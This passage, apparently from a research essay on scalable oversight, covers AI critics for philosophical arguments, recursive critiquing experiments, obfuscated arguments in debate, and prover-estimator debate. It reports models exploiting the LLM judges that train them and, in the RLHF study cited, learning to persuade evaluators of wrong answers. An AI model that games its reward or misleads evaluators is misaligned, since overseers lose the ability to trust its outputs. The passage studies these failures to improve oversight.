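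Ordinary accuracy tests did little to predict how models would exploit the judges used to train them. One judge without reasoning, which had a list of criteria for each request, scored 89.7 out of 100 for agreement with gpt-oss-120b, and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3. Models trained with the first judge soon exploited it in ways that gpt-oss-120b penalized, while those trained with the second found ways to fool gpt-oss-120b as well. LMCA is also an accuracy test, so a judge that matches its expert ratings could still provide a poor reward for training models to argue.

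Models can exploit rewards on checkable tasks too, but the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains why the risk is higher when answers cannot be checked. In areas such as ethical deliberation, every reward is a proxy that a model can increase without reasoning better.

### Flaws that are hard to state or depend on values

A critic may recognize a bad argument but be unable to explain what is wrong with it, as experiments by Saunders and colleagues suggested for some flaws in summaries. An essay can fail even when each paragraph is defensible, if the meaning of a key word shifts gradually between the first page and the last.

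Many flaws in conceptual arguments, such as invalid inferences, misquotations and contradictions, are as definite as a bug in code. Suppose an essay argues that an arms treaty would fail because neither side can count the other's missiles, and later recommends an agreement to limit missile numbers. A critic can quote both passages, and a reader can confirm the conflict without having a view on treaties. Practice at critiquing proofs should help a critic find flaws like this.

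How much this helps depends on how many serious flaws are of this kind, which LMCA's ratings don't record. Adding inspections might fix the contradiction without changing the essay's recommendation. But the most important objection might be that the treaty would reward the side that had already cheated, and checking the text for consistency would not show how much that matters.

Some disagreements about critiques come from differences in values. One reader may reject a housing plan because it forces people to move, while another considers that an acceptable drawback. More training on code can't settle which reader is right. A critic can still make the objection conditional by saying that anyone who believes in a right to choose where to live has to reject the plan or explain why it is an exception. Both readers can check that claim, though they may still disagree about how strong the objection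 is.

### Whether critiques are easier to check than answers

Critics save people effort only if a critique is easier to check than the work it criticizes. A philosophical objection may not be easier to check. For example, a reader may have to settle much of what freedom means to decide whether a comparison between a disability and a government's interference refutes a theory of freedom.

One possible solution is to critique the critique. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* that each further level is easier to judge than the one before. They tested this with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some participants answered the questions. Others wrote first-level critiques, in which they compared two of these answers and gave their own. At the next level, participants also read two of these critiques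 before answering. The table shows the percentage of right answers. The last column shows the result of a majority vote among first-level critiques, with about as much total effort as one critique of critiques.

| Questions | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Vote among critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
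| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 77.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level on all five sets. Participants also became more confident, and on Chinese reading their average time fell from 17.8 to 10.3 minutes. But they had more of other people's work to read at each level, so some improvement was likely even if judging a critique is no easier than judging an answer. Compared with a vote that took the same effort, the extra level gained between zero and four percentage points, which is fewer than three questions.

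The results were less consistent when models wrote the material and people judged it. On hard mathematics questions, people got 43.8% right on their own, 68.8% after reading two answers by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 70.3% after also reading two of its critiques. With another level of critiques, they got 65.6% right. Adding this third level lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons that used models' work.

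Models that did every step themselves mostly struggled to improve on their first answers. A smaller Qwen model gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both answers it read were right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong. More criticism is unlikely to correct a shared mistake if every critic accepts it. In all these experiments, researchers could identify such mistakes with an answer key, but they have nothing comparable for identifying a mistaken intuition about freedom.

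### Errors hidden in long arguments

A critic can sometimes know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Researchers have studied this problem in detail in debates where two models defend opposing answers before a human judge. In the recursive version, one debater divides a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check.

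Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* (December 2020). They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an *obfuscated argument* and had no solution to the problem.

For example, suppose N is a large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can prove that N is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into 100 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these 100 claims is false, but finding it may require an enormous amount of computation. The opponent can only guess, and will usually dispute a true claim and lose. A critic in the same position can say that the conclusion is false, but can't identify the faulty step.

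Many philosophers are confident that Anselm's eleventh-century proof of God's existence fails, but they disagree about which step is wrong. Cooper and colleagues consider obfuscated arguments at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and included clarity among LMCA's ratings partly for this reason. A clarity rating can penalize an obscure critique, but it doesn't help a critic find the error in a long position whose sentences are all clear.

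*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a solution that doesn't require anyone to find the error. The prover, Alice, still divides the claim into smaller ones, but her opponent, the estimator Bob, only has to give the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them can find a mistake in Bob's estimates, Bob wins.

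In the example, Bob can say that each range has a 99% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't show that any particular estimate is wrong unless she can find the factor herself. But her conclusion requires all 100 claims to be true, and if the claims were independent, Bob's estimates would put the chance of that at only about 37%. An argument therefore no longer wins just because nobody can locate its error.

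This also makes some correct arguments fail. If N were prime but Bob couldn't tell, he might give the same estimates, and Alice would lose. The method guarantees success for an honest Alice only if she can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. She needs only one, and for a prime number she could try a short proof whose steps are all easy to check. An honest Bob doesn't need stability to reject false claims. He can win on average against a dishonest Alice with roughly as much computation as she uses.

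Three of the six authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint of the paper. That preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance of one smaller claim given others. The July 2026 version uses the overall probability of each claim.

The theorem assumes that people's judgments of the simplest claims can serve as the standard of truth, and that a question has a proof people can check with such judgments, whether the answer is yes or no. Conceptual questions may meet neither condition, since readers can disagree about even a simple comparison. But the idea behind stability still applies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise claims. If a moral argument needs 20 independent premises and each is 95% likely, the chance that all are true is about 36%. A critic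 can point this out without knowing which premise is false. The objection is weaker against a conclusion with several separate lines of support, because one mistaken premise would weaken it less.

### Critiques that persuade people of false claims

People can accept a false critique because it sounds right, even after checking it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) shows how training can make this worse. Models trained with a reward based on human approval to answer questions and write programs learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers or programs were wrong. This is a serious problem for conceptual questions, where approval of some kind is often the only available reward.

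The same experiment also tested rewarding models only for right answers and for programs that passed their tests. This had fewer harmful side effects and produced more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Critics trained only to reach correct verdicts can also give unconvincing explanations, which matters most on conceptual questions, where the explanation is all a reader can check.

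A critique can also influence people without containing a clear falsehood. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique may have anchored their ratings, though one paper is too little evidence to be sure. Such anchoring would be especially dangerous where agreement among raters stands in for ground truth, because raters who read the same critique would agree more without being more accurate.

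Showing people opposing arguments might protect them from an assistant's wrong verdicts. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the harm seemed to disappear when raters instead saw a debate between two outputs with opposite verdicts. But the debate didn't measurably help when the assistant was right, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored it.

Researchers could measure the danger directly on conceptual questions by giving readers critiques with known logical mistakes, such as the objection to the wrong premise in the Aunt Dahlia argument. The share of readers who accept these critiques would show how easily such mistakes mislead people. This test would be less useful for objections that rest on a misleading comparison, because experts may not agree on which comparisons are misleading.
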